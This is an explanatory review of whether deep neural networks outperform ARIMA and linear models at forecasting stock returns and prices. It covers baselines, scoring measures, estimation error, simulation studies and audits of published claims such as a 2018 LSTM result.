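# Do deep neural networks beat ARIMA and linear models at predicting financial time series?

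## Returns, prices and the baselines a neural network has to beat

Financial time series record what a market did at regular intervals, such as a share's daily closing price, the level of a stock index or an exchange rate. For decades the standard tools for forecasting them were linear models, above all ARIMA, which forecasts a series from its past values and past forecast errors. Deep neural networks are newer. They pass their inputs through several layers of weighted sums and non-linear functions, with weights adjusted during training to fit past data. Many papers report that networks forecast better than ARIMA, linear regression or a naive guess, while others find no gain. These papers often measure different things, so this section starts with what can be forecast and how well a simple forecast does.

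### Prices wander, returns are mostly noise

A *return* is the percentage change in an asset's price over a period,

$$r_{t+1} = \frac{P_{t+1}-P_t}{P_t},$$

where $P_t$ is the price at the end of day $t$. Some studies add dividends to the numerator. An *excess return* subtracts the interest that a risk-free asset, usually a short-term government bill, paid over the same period.

Stock prices behave as though they had no fixed mean, and the textbook chapter *Linear Nonstationary Models* uses them as its example of such series. The simplest model of such a series is the random walk, in which each price equals the last one plus an unpredictable step: $P_{t+1} = P_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$. If the steps have a non-zero average, the series is a random walk with drift. For a walk without drift, the best forecast of any future price is today's price. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage,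 Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) notes that on such a series a complex model has no predictive power beyond this naive forecast and can score better only by chance.

Real prices come close to a random walk. *Random walk* (2017), a worked example with computer code, takes the logarithm of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, over 14,462 observations between January 1950 and April 2008. It tests for a unit root, the property that makes a random walk wander, and the p-value of 0.602 is far too high to reject one. This is limited evidence, because such tests often fail to reject even when there is no unit root. A series with a unit root can also take steps that are slightly predictable, and the argument over neural networks is about that slight predictability.

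Market efficiency is the usual reason to expect little predictability in returns. Suppose public information showed that a share would rise 3% tomorrow. Traders would buy today and push the price up until the gain had gone. Tomorrow's price would then move on news that nobody could forecast today. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, trace the idea from Bachelier's early random-walk model to the work of Samuelson and Fama in the 1960s and 1970s. They also list evidence that some patterns survive: momentum (recent winners tend to keep winning for a while), higher average returns on cheap "value" stocks, and clusters of large price moves, which make the size of tomorrow's move easier to forecast than its direction. An efficient market can still have a positive average return, since investors want payment for bearing risk.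 In practice it can also contain patterns too small to cover the cost of trading on them.

Nau points out in *Notes on the random walk model* that even the average return is very hard to estimate from any finite history, because the drift in stock prices is very small compared with the standard deviation of the steps. If daily returns average 0.03% with a standard deviation of 1%, the standard error of an average over $n$ days is $1\%/\sqrt{n}$, so the average is two standard errors above zero only after about 4,400 trading days, or nearly 18 years. A forecaster who knew the true average would reduce the mean squared error by only 0.09% compared with always forecasting zero, so even useful forecasts of daily returns score poorly on ordinary measures of fit.

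### The linear baselines

The *persistence forecast*, also called the random-walk or naive forecast, is $\hat P_{t+1} = P_t$. Leaving dividends aside, it is the same forecast as $\hat r_{t+1} = 0$. The *historical average* allows for drift by forecasting the mean of all past returns:

$$\hat r_{t+1} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} r_s .$$

An AR(1) model predicts the next return from the last one: $\hat r_{t+1} = c + \phi r_t$. Moves tend to continue if $\phi$ is positive and reverse if it is negative. If $\phi = 0$, the forecast is constant, in effect the historical average.

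ARIMA generalises this. It first differences the series $d$ times, replacing each value by its change from the one before, and then regresses the differenced series $y'$ on $p$ of its own past values and $q$ past errors. The chapter *Non-seasonal ARIMA models* writes it as

$$y'_t = c + \phi_1 y'_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y'_{t-p} + \theta_1 e_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q e_{t-q} + e_t .$$

Nau's *Slides on ARIMA models* lists several simple forecasts that are special cases of ARIMA. ARIMA(0,0,0) with a constant is the mean, ARIMA(0,1,0) is the random walk, and ARIMA(0,1,0) with a constant is the random walk with drift. So a network that "beats ARIMA" on a price series may have beaten only the random walk's forecast, which repeats the last price, or a slightly noisier version of it. Hewamalage and colleagues add that ARIMA copes with wandering series only because it differences them, and that a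 researcher can do the same for any machine-learning model. A comparison that feeds raw prices to the network and differenced prices to ARIMA therefore partly tests preprocessing.

Linear regression brings in other predictors, such as interest rates, company accounts or technical indicators. With the predictors in a vector $x_t$, the forecast is $\hat y_{t+1} = \beta_0 + x_t^\top \beta$, and ordinary least squares picks the coefficients that minimise the squared errors on past data. Penalised versions add a charge for large coefficients:

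$$\min_{\beta_0,\beta}\ \sum_t \left(y_{t+1}-\beta_0-x_t^\top\beta\right)^2 + \lambda_1\sum_j|\beta_j| + \lambda_2\sum_j \beta_j^2 .$$

This is the elastic net. It reduces to ridge regression when $\lambda_1 = 0$, which shrinks every coefficient but drops none, and to the lasso when $\lambda_2 = 0$, which sets some coefficients to exactly zero. As the penalties grow, all the coefficients go to zero and the forecast of returns becomes their average over the training data, which is a sensible forecast when the predictors carry little information.

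Persistence, which uses the last price as the forecast for the next, can be surprisingly hard to beat. When Sitaula and Opitz forecast the next day's S&P 500 level between September 2021 and July 2025, persistence had a typical error of 53.16 index points. Their five linear regressions, which used eight predictors in addition to the last close, had errors between 54.63 and 55.19. The correlation between forecast and outcome was above 0.99 in every case, including persistence, which suggests that a good fit to price levels means little.

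One more linear baseline turns up in nearly every recent machine-learning comparison. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, introduced DLinear as a deliberately simple rival to large networks. It takes a window of past values, computes a moving average as the trend, treats what is left as a remainder, applies a separate linear layer to each part and adds the two results. The name suggests something richer than linear regression. Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, proved that it is not. A moving average is itself a linear operation, so the trend is $Dx$ for some fixed matrix $D$, and the DLinear forecast is

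$$B(x - Dx) + C(Dx) + b = (B - BD + CD)\,x + b ,$$

which is a linear function of the window. Conversely, setting $B = C = A$ produces any linear function $Ax + b$ one likes. The two models can express exactly the same forecasts.

A related model, NLinear, subtracts the last value of the window before its linear layer and adds it back afterwards. Toner and Darlow showed that this is equivalent to linear regression with weights that sum to one. For a one-day price forecast, that means the last price plus a linear function of recent price changes, which is an ARIMA model with one difference and no lagged error terms. They also found that solving the regression exactly, instead of training it step by step like a network, gave better forecasts in 72% of their test settings. Linear regression, DLinear and NLinear are so similar that a paper using all three has roughly one baseline.

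### How three kinds of network make a forecast

A *feed-forward network* takes all its inputs at once, such as the last twenty returns or a list of company characteristics. Each unit in the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a non-linear function. Any further hidden layers do the same with the previous layer's outputs, and the last layer combines the results into one number, the forecast.

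A long short-term memory (LSTM) network processes the window one day at a time, updating a memory $c_t$ each day by $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t$, where $\odot$ is element-wise multiplication. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory to keep, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much to add of the candidate $\tilde c_t$, which is computed from the new data. After the last day, a linear layer turns the final state into the forecast.

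A *transformer* converts each past day, or block of days, into a vector and adds a code for its position in time. Instead of keeping such a running memory, it then repeatedly replaces every vector with a weighted average of all of them. The weights, called attention, depend on how well the vectors match one another. Zeng and colleagues argue that attention by itself ignores order, which matters most in a series of plain numbers, and that position codes only partly fix this. On a benchmark of eight daily exchange rates, repeating the last value beat all five transformers they tried by around 45%. Those five designs date from 2022 or earlier.

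A feed-forward network with no hidden layer is a linear regression. Many networks with hidden layers use the function ReLU, which returns its input when positive and zero otherwise. Since any number $z$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$, two such hidden units are enough to reproduce any linear forecast exactly. An LSTM passes its signals through curved functions, so it can only approximate a linear autoregression, but because the curves are almost straight near zero, the approximation can be as close as one likes over a bounded range of inputs. A transformer can reproduce a linear model if it has a direct path from the input window to a final linear layer, though rescaling steps along the way usually prevent an exact match. A network that can reproduce a linear model may still forecast worse than one, because estimating its extra weights from the same noisy data adds error, which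 grows with the number of weights.

### Scores

The *root mean squared error* over $n$ forecasts is

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_t (y_t - \hat y_t)^2} .$$

It comes in the units of the target, so an RMSE of 50 index points means one thing when the index stands at 1,000 and another at 6,000. Hyndman and Koehler (2005), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed a scale-free alternative, the *mean absolute scaled error* or MASE. It divides the average absolute error of the forecast by the average absolute error that a naive forecast made on the training data:

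$$\mathrm{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_t |y_t-\hat y_t|}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{s=2}^{T}|y_s-y_{s-1}|} ,$$

where $T$ is the length of the training data. Below one, the model's error is smaller than the naive one. The measure has traps. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that forecasts many steps ahead can score far above one simply because the denominator describes an easier, one-step task. Another trap is peculiar to finance. If the target is a return, the naive forecast in the denominator predicts that tomorrow's *return* will repeat today's, which is a dreadful forecast of noise. For independent, normally distributed returns with mean zero, always forecasting zero already scores about 0.71. A MASE below one is informative for prices and close to meaningless for returns.

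Finance papers mostly use *out-of-sample R²*, which is one minus the model's squared error divided by that of a simple forecast, on data that played no part in the fitting. Two versions circulate:

$$R^2_{\text{zero}} = 1-\frac{\sum_t (r_t-\hat r_t)^2}{\sum_t r_t^2}, \qquad R^2_{\text{avg}} = 1-\frac{\sum_t (r_t-\hat r_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t-\bar r_{t-1})^2} .$$

In the second, $\bar r_{t-1}$ is the historical average up to the day before. For a whole market over long periods, the historical average is normally harder to beat than zero, because the drift is real and a long record can roughly estimate it. For a single stock, the average is so noisy that a forecast of zero usually does better, so comparing a model with the average makes the model look better than it is. Readers therefore need to know which benchmark was used to interpret a reported figure.

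*Directional accuracy* is the share of periods in which the forecast had the right sign. In a market that rises on 54 days out of 100, a forecaster who says "up" every day is right 54% of the time, so a model has to beat 54%, not the 50% expected from random guessing.

The *Sharpe ratio* of a trading strategy built on the forecasts is its average excess return divided by the standard deviation of its excess returns. Saly-Kaufmann, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?*, annualize the daily ratio by multiplying it by $\sqrt{252}$, for the 252 trading days in a year. They also separate gross returns from net returns, which deduct a cost proportional to every change of position. A strategy whose signal reverses daily can have a good gross Sharpe ratio and still lose money after costs.

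Any of these scores can differ between two models by luck. The *Diebold–Mariano test* takes the difference between the two models' losses in each period, for instance $d_t = e_{1,t}^2 - e_{2,t}^2$, and divides the average difference by its standard error:

$$\mathrm{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\widehat{\mathrm{se}}(\bar d)} .$$

In large samples, test statistics beyond about ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes the test as agnostic about the loss function, so it works with squared errors, absolute errors or other losses. The standard error must allow for correlation between the loss differences, which arises when forecasts several days ahead overlap.

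### Keeping the future out of the fit

A fair test needs data that played no part in building the model. Researchers split the data chronologically into three parts. They fit the weights on the *training* data, use the *validation* data to choose settings such as network size or penalty strength, and compute the score once on the *test* data. Sitaula and Opitz take the period from January 2006 to about September 2021, train on the first nine tenths, validate on the last tenth, and test on roughly the next 966 days.

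A single train-test split tests a model on only one stretch of market history. In a *walk-forward test*, which statisticians call rolling-origin evaluation, the researcher fits the model on past data, forecasts the next period, moves the starting point forward and repeats. The training data can grow at each step (an expanding window) or keep a fixed length by dropping the oldest observations (a rolling window). Hewamalage and colleagues note that researchers usually refit ARIMA at every step but retrain machine-learning models only occasionally, feeding them the new data in between. Both practices are legitimate, but it would not be legitimate to give the network the previous day's price every morning while ARIMA forecasts the whole test period from its first day. A persistence forecast made from the first day alone would be a flat line.

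Leakage occurs when information from the test period enters the fit, and it can be hard to spot. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of normalising or smoothing the whole series before splitting it, which lets later prices alter earlier inputs. They also describe a one-day-ahead forecast that needs a summary of the full day, but whose users finish work at 5 p.m., before that summary is available.

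### Five days, three forecasts

Suppose a stock's daily returns over one week are +1.0%, −0.5%, +0.8%, −1.2% and +0.4%. Its historical average, taken from an unusually good period, is 0.3% a day. A network forecasts +0.1%, +0.1%, −0.1%, −0.1% and +0.1% for the same five days.

| Forecast | Sum of squared errors | RMSE (percentage points) | R² against zero | R² against historical average | Right direction |
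|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero return | 3.49 | 0.835 | 0% | 4.1% | – |
| Historical average (0.3%) | 3.64 | 0.853 | −4.3% | 0% | 3 of 5 |
| Network | 3.28 | 0.810 | 6.0% | 9.9% | 3 of 5 |

The three RMSEs are nearly the same, as they will be whenever noise dominates. The network's R² is 6.0% against the forecast of zero and 9.9% against the historical average, which is such a poor benchmark that the forecast of zero has an R² of 4.1% against it. The network and a constant forecast of "up" have the same directional accuracy. Buying when the network's forecast is positive and selling short when it is negative earns 1.3% before costs, compared with 0.5% for holding the stock all week, because the network was right on the day of the largest move.

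None of this is evidence of skill, because the Diebold–Mariano statistic for the network against the zero forecast is about 0.6, which is not statistically significant. An R² of 6% would also be extraordinarily high for daily returns. If a forecast has the right scale and its errors are independent, the number of trading days needed to show a significant improvement over the zero forecast is roughly 15 divided by its R². An R² of 0.5% therefore takes about 3,000 days, or twelve years.

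To judge a claim that a network beat a linear model, a reader needs to know the target, the inputs each model received, the baseline and the score. In Sitaula and Opitz's S&P 500 test, the target is the next day's index level, and the inputs are the last close, five macroeconomic series and three technical indicators. The baseline is persistence, and the score is RMSE in index points.

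## Theory and simulations: when a flexible model can beat a linear one

A network's extra weights add estimation error, so it predicts better than a linear model only if the non-linear patterns it learns improve its forecasts more than that error worsens them. Algebra gives a rough estimate of how large the patterns must be. To test whether networks find them, researchers simulate returns from a process they choose.

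### What each extra coefficient costs

Suppose that tomorrow's return is a predictable part plus noise, $r_{t+1} = x_t^\top\beta + \varepsilon_{t+1}$, where $x_t$ holds $p$ predictors, everything has mean zero and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. If $V$ is the variance of the return, then $\rho = 1-\sigma^2/V$ is the share that someone who knew $\beta$ could predict. A forecaster has to estimate $\beta$ from $T$ past days. Ordinary least squares gives

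$$\hat\beta = \beta + (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\varepsilon ,$$

where $X$ stacks the past predictors and $\varepsilon$ the past noise. The estimate is right on average, but some of the past noise ends up in it. If the predictors have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the errors in the coefficients have a covariance of about $\sigma^2\Sigma^{-1}/T$. On a new day, the forecast therefore misses the predictable part by an amount whose expected square is

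$$E\left[\left(x^\top(\hat\beta-\beta)\right)^2\right] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{T}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma\Sigma^{-1}\right) = \sigma^2\,\frac{p}{T} .$$

The covariance matrix cancels, so only the number of predictors matters. Adding the new day's own noise gives a mean squared error of $\sigma^2(1+p/T)$. Dividing by $V$ gives the expected out-of-sample R² against a forecast of zero:

$$R^2 \approx 1-(1-\rho)\left(1+\frac{p}{T}\right) = \rho-(1-\rho)\,\frac{p}{T} .$$

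The approximation holds only if $p$ is much smaller than $T$, the noise is independent from day to day, and the relationship stays the same.

Suppose $\rho = 0.5\%$, which would be a good signal for daily returns, and $T = 2{,}500$ days, about ten years. Five predictors that together carry the whole signal give an expected R² of about +0.3%. If the same signal is spread over 50 predictors, the expected R² is about −1.5%, worse than forecasting zero every day. The break-even point is 12 predictors.

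On the training data, the error has the opposite sign because the regression fits the noise. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) describes regressing pure noise on irrelevant predictors. With one predictor for every 20 observations, the in-sample R² is typically about 5%. In the example with 50 predictors, the in-sample R² would be about +2.5%, five times the true predictable share.

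All this assumes that the regression has the right form. If it leaves something out, such as the product of two predictors, then even with perfect coefficients it could explain only a smaller share $\rho_m$. The shortfall is bias, and the formula still holds approximately with $\rho_m$ in place of $\rho$. For example, if the linear effects of five predictors explain 0.3% of the variance of daily returns, and their squares and products explain another 0.2%, a linear model fitted to 2,500 days has an expected R² of about +0.1%. Adding the five squares and ten products raises expected R² by 0.2 percentage points, but estimating their 15 coefficients lowers it by 0.6. The larger model therefore has an expected R² of about −0.3% even though it is the true one, and it overtakes the linear model only after about 7,500 days, or 30 years. The number of squares and products grows quickly with the number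 of predictors, reaching 1,275 for 50 predictors.

A network does not pay this price for every one of its weights, since training holds many of them back. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, derive a more general version of the formula. For any model whose forecast is a weighted sum of past outcomes, the true R² exceeds the out-of-sample R² by at least $\mathcal{L}(1-\rho)$ in large samples. The term $\mathcal{L}$ depends on the predictors and the fitting method. For ordinary least squares it is about $p/T$, which gives back the formula above. For ridge regression with penalty strength $z$ it is roughly

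$$\mathcal{L} \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_j\left(\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+z}\right)^2 ,$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances of uncorrelated combinations of the predictors. A combination counts as nearly one full coefficient if its variance is large compared with the penalty, and as almost nothing if it is small. Very wide networks trained by gradient descent also produce forecasts close to weighted sums of past outcomes, so a similar calculation applies to them. The number of weights in a network is therefore a poor guide to its estimation error.

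Chen and colleagues tested this with real monthly predictors, such as dividend yields and bond spreads, and an artificial target whose predictable share they set. They expanded the predictors into as many as 20,000 random non-linear features and fitted ridge regressions with a weak penalty. Out-of-sample R² fell quickly as the number of features grew, even though larger sets could represent the true relationship better.

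The algebra also means that a negative out-of-sample R² does not prove that returns are unpredictable. Chen and colleagues apply their correction to standardised monthly US market returns and infer a true R² of at least 20%, compared with their estimate of 1–2% for the best existing models. The 20% figure is surprisingly high and depends on the theory's assumptions about the noise. Even if it is right, nobody yet knows how to make forecasts that accurate.

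### Penalties and pooling

A penalty reduces estimation error but also loses some of the signal. If the 50 predictors in the example above are uncorrelated and equally useful, a typical true coefficient is only half as large as the typical error in its estimate. The best ridge penalty shrinks every estimate by about 80%. This loses 0.32 percentage points of the 0.5% signal but reduces the R² lost to estimation error from 2 points to 0.08, so the expected R² rises from −1.5% to +0.1%. If the coefficients and the noise are normally distributed, no other method, linear or non-linear, can do better than ridge with the right penalty.

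The kind of penalty also matters. In *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?*, Shen and Xiu (2025) study predictors so weak that a forecast of zero is close to the best possible. They prove that ridge beats the zero forecast over a broad range of penalties, while the lasso does not beat it at any penalty. The lasso has to select which predictors to keep, and when signals are this weak, it cannot separate useful predictors from those that fit the data by chance.

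In their simulations, there was a similar split among tree ensembles, which are non-linear models that combine many small decision trees. Random forests, which average their trees and use nearly all the predictors, beat a forecast of zero. Boosted trees, which add trees one at a time and tend to rely on few predictors, did not. Neural networks forecast well with a ridge-style penalty on their weights, but worse with a lasso-style penalty.

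A linear model without a penalty can predict very poorly on real data. *Foreign Signal Radar* (2025) forecasts the daily returns of S&P 500 stocks from foreign signals. Ordinary least squares had a negative out-of-sample R² for every stock. In an average quarter, the R² was positive for 23.5% of the stocks with the lasso and 7.7% with neural networks.

Penalties can help much more when signals are strong. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) shows that well-tuned ridge regression can recover part of a signal even when predictors outnumber observations. This possibility is central to the dispute over very large models of the stock market.

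More data also help. A stock's history can't be lengthened, but a researcher can fit one model to many stocks at once, assuming the same coefficients apply to all. If the noise in $N$ stocks were independent, the loss from estimation would fall from $p/T$ to $p/(NT)$. With 500 stocks, the loss from estimating 50 coefficients would be 0.004 percentage points instead of 2.

Stocks are far from independent, because the same news moves many of them together. Suppose that the noise in any two stocks has correlation $c$. For a predictor that takes the same value for every stock, such as an interest rate, $N$ stocks carry as much information as

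$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)c}$$

independent ones. If $c = 0.25$, 500 stocks are worth about four, and adding thousands more never takes the number above four. Pooling helps more with predictors that differ between stocks, such as company size, because a shock that hits all stocks equally drops out when the model compares one stock with another. Shocks that hit similar companies, such as all small ones, remain.

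### Simulated stocks, with and without interactions

A simulation can show whether a method finds a known pattern and how much data it needs. It cannot show which process real markets follow, because the researcher chose the process being simulated. *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2018) addresses this by simulating two different markets. Each had 200 stocks and 180 months, split equally into training, validation and test periods. In the larger version, the models used 200 predictors, made up of 100 company characteristics and the same 100 multiplied by a slow-moving market-wide variable.

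In the first market, expected returns were a linear function of three of those predictors. In the second, they depended on the square of one characteristic, the product of that characteristic and a second, and the sign of a third multiplied by the market-wide variable. Gu and colleagues set the predictable share at about 5% in both. The table gives the average out-of-sample R² over 100 simulated histories, measured against the average return in the training data.

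| Method | Linear market | Market with interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on the true terms only | 5.52% | 5.40% |
| Least squares on all 200 predictors | −1.35% | −7.75% |
| Ridge | 3.39% | 0.23% |
| Lasso | 4.25% | 0.61% |
| A curve for each predictor, no interactions | 4.08% | 1.17% |
| Random forest | 3.30% | 3.02% |
| Boosted trees | 3.33% | 2.84% |
| Neural networks, one to five hidden layers | 4.14% to 4.28% | 2.20% to 2.91% |

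In the first column, which covers the linear market, the lasso and the networks are practically tied, so a carefully regularised network lost almost nothing from its ability to fit nonlinear patterns that did not exist. Gu and colleagues say that linear methods dominate in this market, and they do beat the trees. The lasso led the networks slightly at longer horizons, reaching 16.8% for annual returns against their 15.6% to 16.1%.

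In the second market, the linear models captured almost nothing, while the trees and networks captured about half of what was predictable. Most of their advantage came from interactions between predictors, since the model with a separate curve for each predictor reached only 1.17%. Among the networks, two hidden layers gave the best result and five the worst.

The lasso beats ridge in this simulation, whereas Shen and Xiu found the reverse. In Gu and colleagues' linear market, three strong predictors contain the whole signal, so it helps to keep a few predictors and drop the rest, as the lasso does.

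The least-squares row shows how little pooling stocks can add. With 12,000 training observations and independent stocks, the regression on all 200 predictors should have trailed the regression on the true three by about 1.6 percentage points. In the linear market it trailed by 6.9. Common shocks, which explain about 40% of the variation in these stocks, account for part of the difference. The slow-moving predictors account for more, since 60 months cover only part of their range.

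A predictable share of 5% a month is also high compared with the 0.33% to 0.40% that the best networks and trees in the same paper reached on real stocks. When the signal is this weak, a network needs far more data to find the same kind of interaction.

### Simulated daily returns, then the S&P 500

Berger (2025), in *Deep Learning and Econometric Time Series Analysis*, gave networks a linear process to learn from a single series. The simulated returns follow

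$$r_t = \phi_0 + 0.8\,r_{t-1} + 0.1\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t ,$$

with a volatility that rises after large moves and fades slowly. This is an ARMA model, which is ARIMA without differencing, combined with a GARCH model, the standard description of clustered volatility. Berger simulated 1,280 days, about five years. The networks trained on the first 768 days, the next 256 served for validation and the last 256 for testing.

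Berger tested three kinds of network: the LSTM, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is a pared-down LSTM, and the simple recurrent network, which updates its memory without gates. The networks had one to four layers, with 5 to 100 units per layer. Combined with eight batch sizes and 19 training lengths, this made 9,120 configurations. Berger also tried several rates of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

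The simplest design, a simple recurrent network with one layer of 50 units, had the lowest test RMSE, at 0.253, compared with 0.307 for the chosen LSTM and 0.310 for the chosen GRU. A four-layer LSTM fitted the training data best of all the LSTMs, with an RMSE of 0.207, but its RMSE on the test data was 0.393. The errors of the LSTMs and GRUs were still correlated from one day to the next, so these networks had missed part of a linear pattern that an ARMA model describes with two coefficients. The ranking stayed the same across 14 variations of the process and the dropout rate.

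Berger's table of simulation results has no row for ARMA, so it compares the networks only with one another. With these coefficients, about 69% of the variance of the simulated returns is predictable from the past, compared with 0.5% in the example above. If LSTMs struggle to learn such a strong linear pattern from three years of data, a weak one should be even harder to learn.

The second half of the study uses real daily S&P 500 returns. For each year from 2018 to 2022, Berger fitted ARMA models and networks to roughly the preceding four years, then forecast that year one day at a time using only past returns as inputs. The table shows the test RMSE in percentage points. A dash means no configuration of that network outperformed ARMA.

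| Test year | ARMA | Simple recurrent | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.099 | 1.097 | 1.088 | 1.094 |
| 2019 | 0.791 | 0.787 | 0.775 | 0.781 |
| 2020 | 2.171 | 2.038 | – | – |
| 2021 | 0.860 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 1.585 | 1.409 | 1.408 | 1.524 |

Berger concludes that the simple recurrent network is a solid alternative to ARMA, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. In 2018 and 2019 the selected ARMA model had no lags, so the networks narrowly beat a constant forecast. Berger picked the network settings for each year by looking at that year's test errors, and the best of many configurations will often beat a benchmark by luck. The study's more than 512,000 forecasts come from running many configurations over the same 1,280 test days. The Diebold–Mariano tests, which appear to compare the fits on the training years, showed no significant difference for 2018, 2019 or 2020.

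The large gain in 2022 has a different problem. In Berger's summary statistics, the standard deviation of returns that year is 1.51%, so a forecast of zero would have had an RMSE of about 1.51 and beaten the ARMA model. The best networks' RMSE of 1.41 would imply an R² of about 13% relative to that zero forecast, which is hard to believe for daily returns on a major index.

### Simulated volatility, jumps and regimes

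Real returns have features that Berger's process mostly lacks, such as sudden jumps and long spells of good or bad markets. *FinStressTS* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built around six such features: clustered volatility, volatility with a long memory, extreme returns, switches between market regimes, jumps that trigger more jumps, and rare jumps separated by quiet periods. Each feature comes in five versions, giving 30 settings, each with 50 related series of 2,000 steps. The models forecast the next value from the previous 96. The score is the average absolute error divided by the standard deviation of the test data.

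A linear model had the lowest error in all 30 settings. It was AR(1) in 27 of them, DLinear in two, and a regression on daily, weekly and monthly averages in one. Depending on the setting, the best of the six transformers had an error 0.1% to 4.3% higher than the best linear model's. Autoformer and FEDformer, two transformers built to find seasonal patterns, did much worse, with errors 6% to 8% higher than AR(1)'s in the basic setting for clustered volatility.

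Sun and colleagues say this is because simple models are robust to noise while transformers overfit it. The equations in their appendix suggest a simpler reason. In the first three families, the expected return is constant, so the only thing to forecast is an average. In the other three, the process includes a linear AR(1) term.

The scores support this. On normally distributed noise, a constant forecast would score $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.798$, and AR(1) scored 0.797 in the basic setting for clustered volatility. The benchmark doesn't report the historical average, which would probably have matched AR(1) there. These settings therefore measure how much flexibility worsens forecasts when the expected return has no non-linear pattern. The better transformers scored about 1% worse.

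Sun and colleagues also trained the models on 100 to 1,200 steps. With clustered volatility or extreme returns, the networks stopped improving after about 40% of the training data, as expected if there was little left to learn. To forecast the whole distribution of the next return comparably well, the more flexible networks needed two to three times as much data as simpler models.

Regime switching was the exception. The average return there depends on a hidden market state that a network can try to infer from the recent past, and errors were still falling at the largest training sizes. In the basic version, the best transformer came within 0.1% of AR(1) but had still not beaten it with 1,200 training steps for each of 50 series.

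## Studies of a single stock or index, and audits of their methods

In the most common test on real data, researchers fit a neural network and an ARIMA model to the earlier part of one price series, use each to forecast the rest, and compare the errors. They have published a great many of these studies because the data are free and the networks are small enough to train on a laptop. Some of the largest claims in favor of neural networks come from these studies.

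### The 2018 claim of an 85% improvement

Siami Namin and Siami Namin (2018), in *Forecasting Economic and Financial Time Series*, reported that an LSTM cut forecast errors by 84–87% on average compared with ARIMA. They used six stock-index series (five monthly and one weekly) and six monthly economic series, such as the US money stock. Both models forecast each series from its past values alone. The first 70% of each series was for training and the rest for testing. The ARIMA model always had five lags and one difference, and they refitted it after every observation. The LSTM had four units, and they trained it for a single pass through the training data.

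| Index | ARIMA RMSE | LSTM RMSE | Implied R² of the LSTM against ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei 225 | 766.5 | 105.3 | 98.1% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 135.6 | 22.2 | 97.3% |
| Hang Seng | 1,307.0 | 141.7 | 98.8% |
| S&P 500 | 55.3 | 7.8 | 98.0% |
| Dow Jones, monthly | 517.0 | 77.6 | 97.7% |
| Dow Jones, weekly | 287.6 | 30.6 | 98.9% |

The last column, calculated from the two errors, shows how implausible the result is. On a stock index, this ARIMA model should forecast much like persistence, so the LSTM would have had to predict about 98% of the variance of next month's change. The best networks and trees in Gu and colleagues' study predicted less than half a percent for individual stocks. If monthly changes are roughly normal, a model with an R² of 98% would predict the direction correctly in about 95 months out of 100.

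The printed algorithm suggests a possible explanation. Its loop over the test data passes `test[i]` to the network and then compares the forecast with the same `test[i]`. If the program ran that way, the network only had to reproduce a number it had just received. The listing doesn't prove that this happened, because the authors say they left out some steps, including a transformation of the data. But a four-unit network is unlikely to have found such a strong pattern in one pass through a few hundred months of prices, and the authors found that more passes, up to 100, brought no improvement.

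The 84% figure for the economic series is also flawed because it compares RMSEs averaged across series in different units. ARIMA's RMSEs for the six series sum to 36.0, and the money stock accounts for 30.2 of that. The six percentage reductions average 47%, and the reduction for medical prices was only 1%.

The paper has no persistence forecast. A follow-up from the same group, *A Comparative Analysis of Forecasting Financial Time Series* (2019), extended the comparison to a bidirectional LSTM, which reads each window forwards and backwards.

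### Why errors in price levels mislead

Suppose an index stands at 5,000 and typically moves by 1% a day. Persistence then has an RMSE of about 50 points. A model that predicts a share $R^2$ of the variance of daily returns has an RMSE of

$$50\sqrt{1-R^2} .$$

An R² of 1%, which would be excellent for daily returns, lowers the RMSE only from 50 to 49.75, and even an R² of 5% lowers it only to 48.7. A useful forecast therefore has almost the same RMSE as a useless one, and a reduction of 30% or more is a reason to look for a mistake.

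A forecast can have a percentage error of around 1% and still be less accurate than persistence, which repeats yesterday's close. *High-performance stock index trading* (2019) calculated the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of persistence on the S&P 500. It was 0.64% over that paper's own test period, and 0.83% over the period that Baek and Kim had used in a 2018 study of a neural network. Baek and Kim's network had a MAPE of 1.08%, about 30% higher than that of persistence over the same period.

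The last price is the best forecast of a random walk, so a well-trained network will nearly copy it.

The copy also correlates almost perfectly with the outcome. If daily changes have standard deviation $\sigma_\Delta$ and the index level has standard deviation $\sigma_P$ over the test period, the correlation between today's price and tomorrow's is approximately

$$1-\frac{\sigma_\Delta^2}{2\sigma_P^2} .$$

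With daily changes of 50 points and a level that varies by 700 points over a few years, repeating the previous day's price gives a correlation of 0.997 with the actual price. Repeating the price from a week earlier still gives about 0.987. The correlation is high because the index moved over a wide range during the test.

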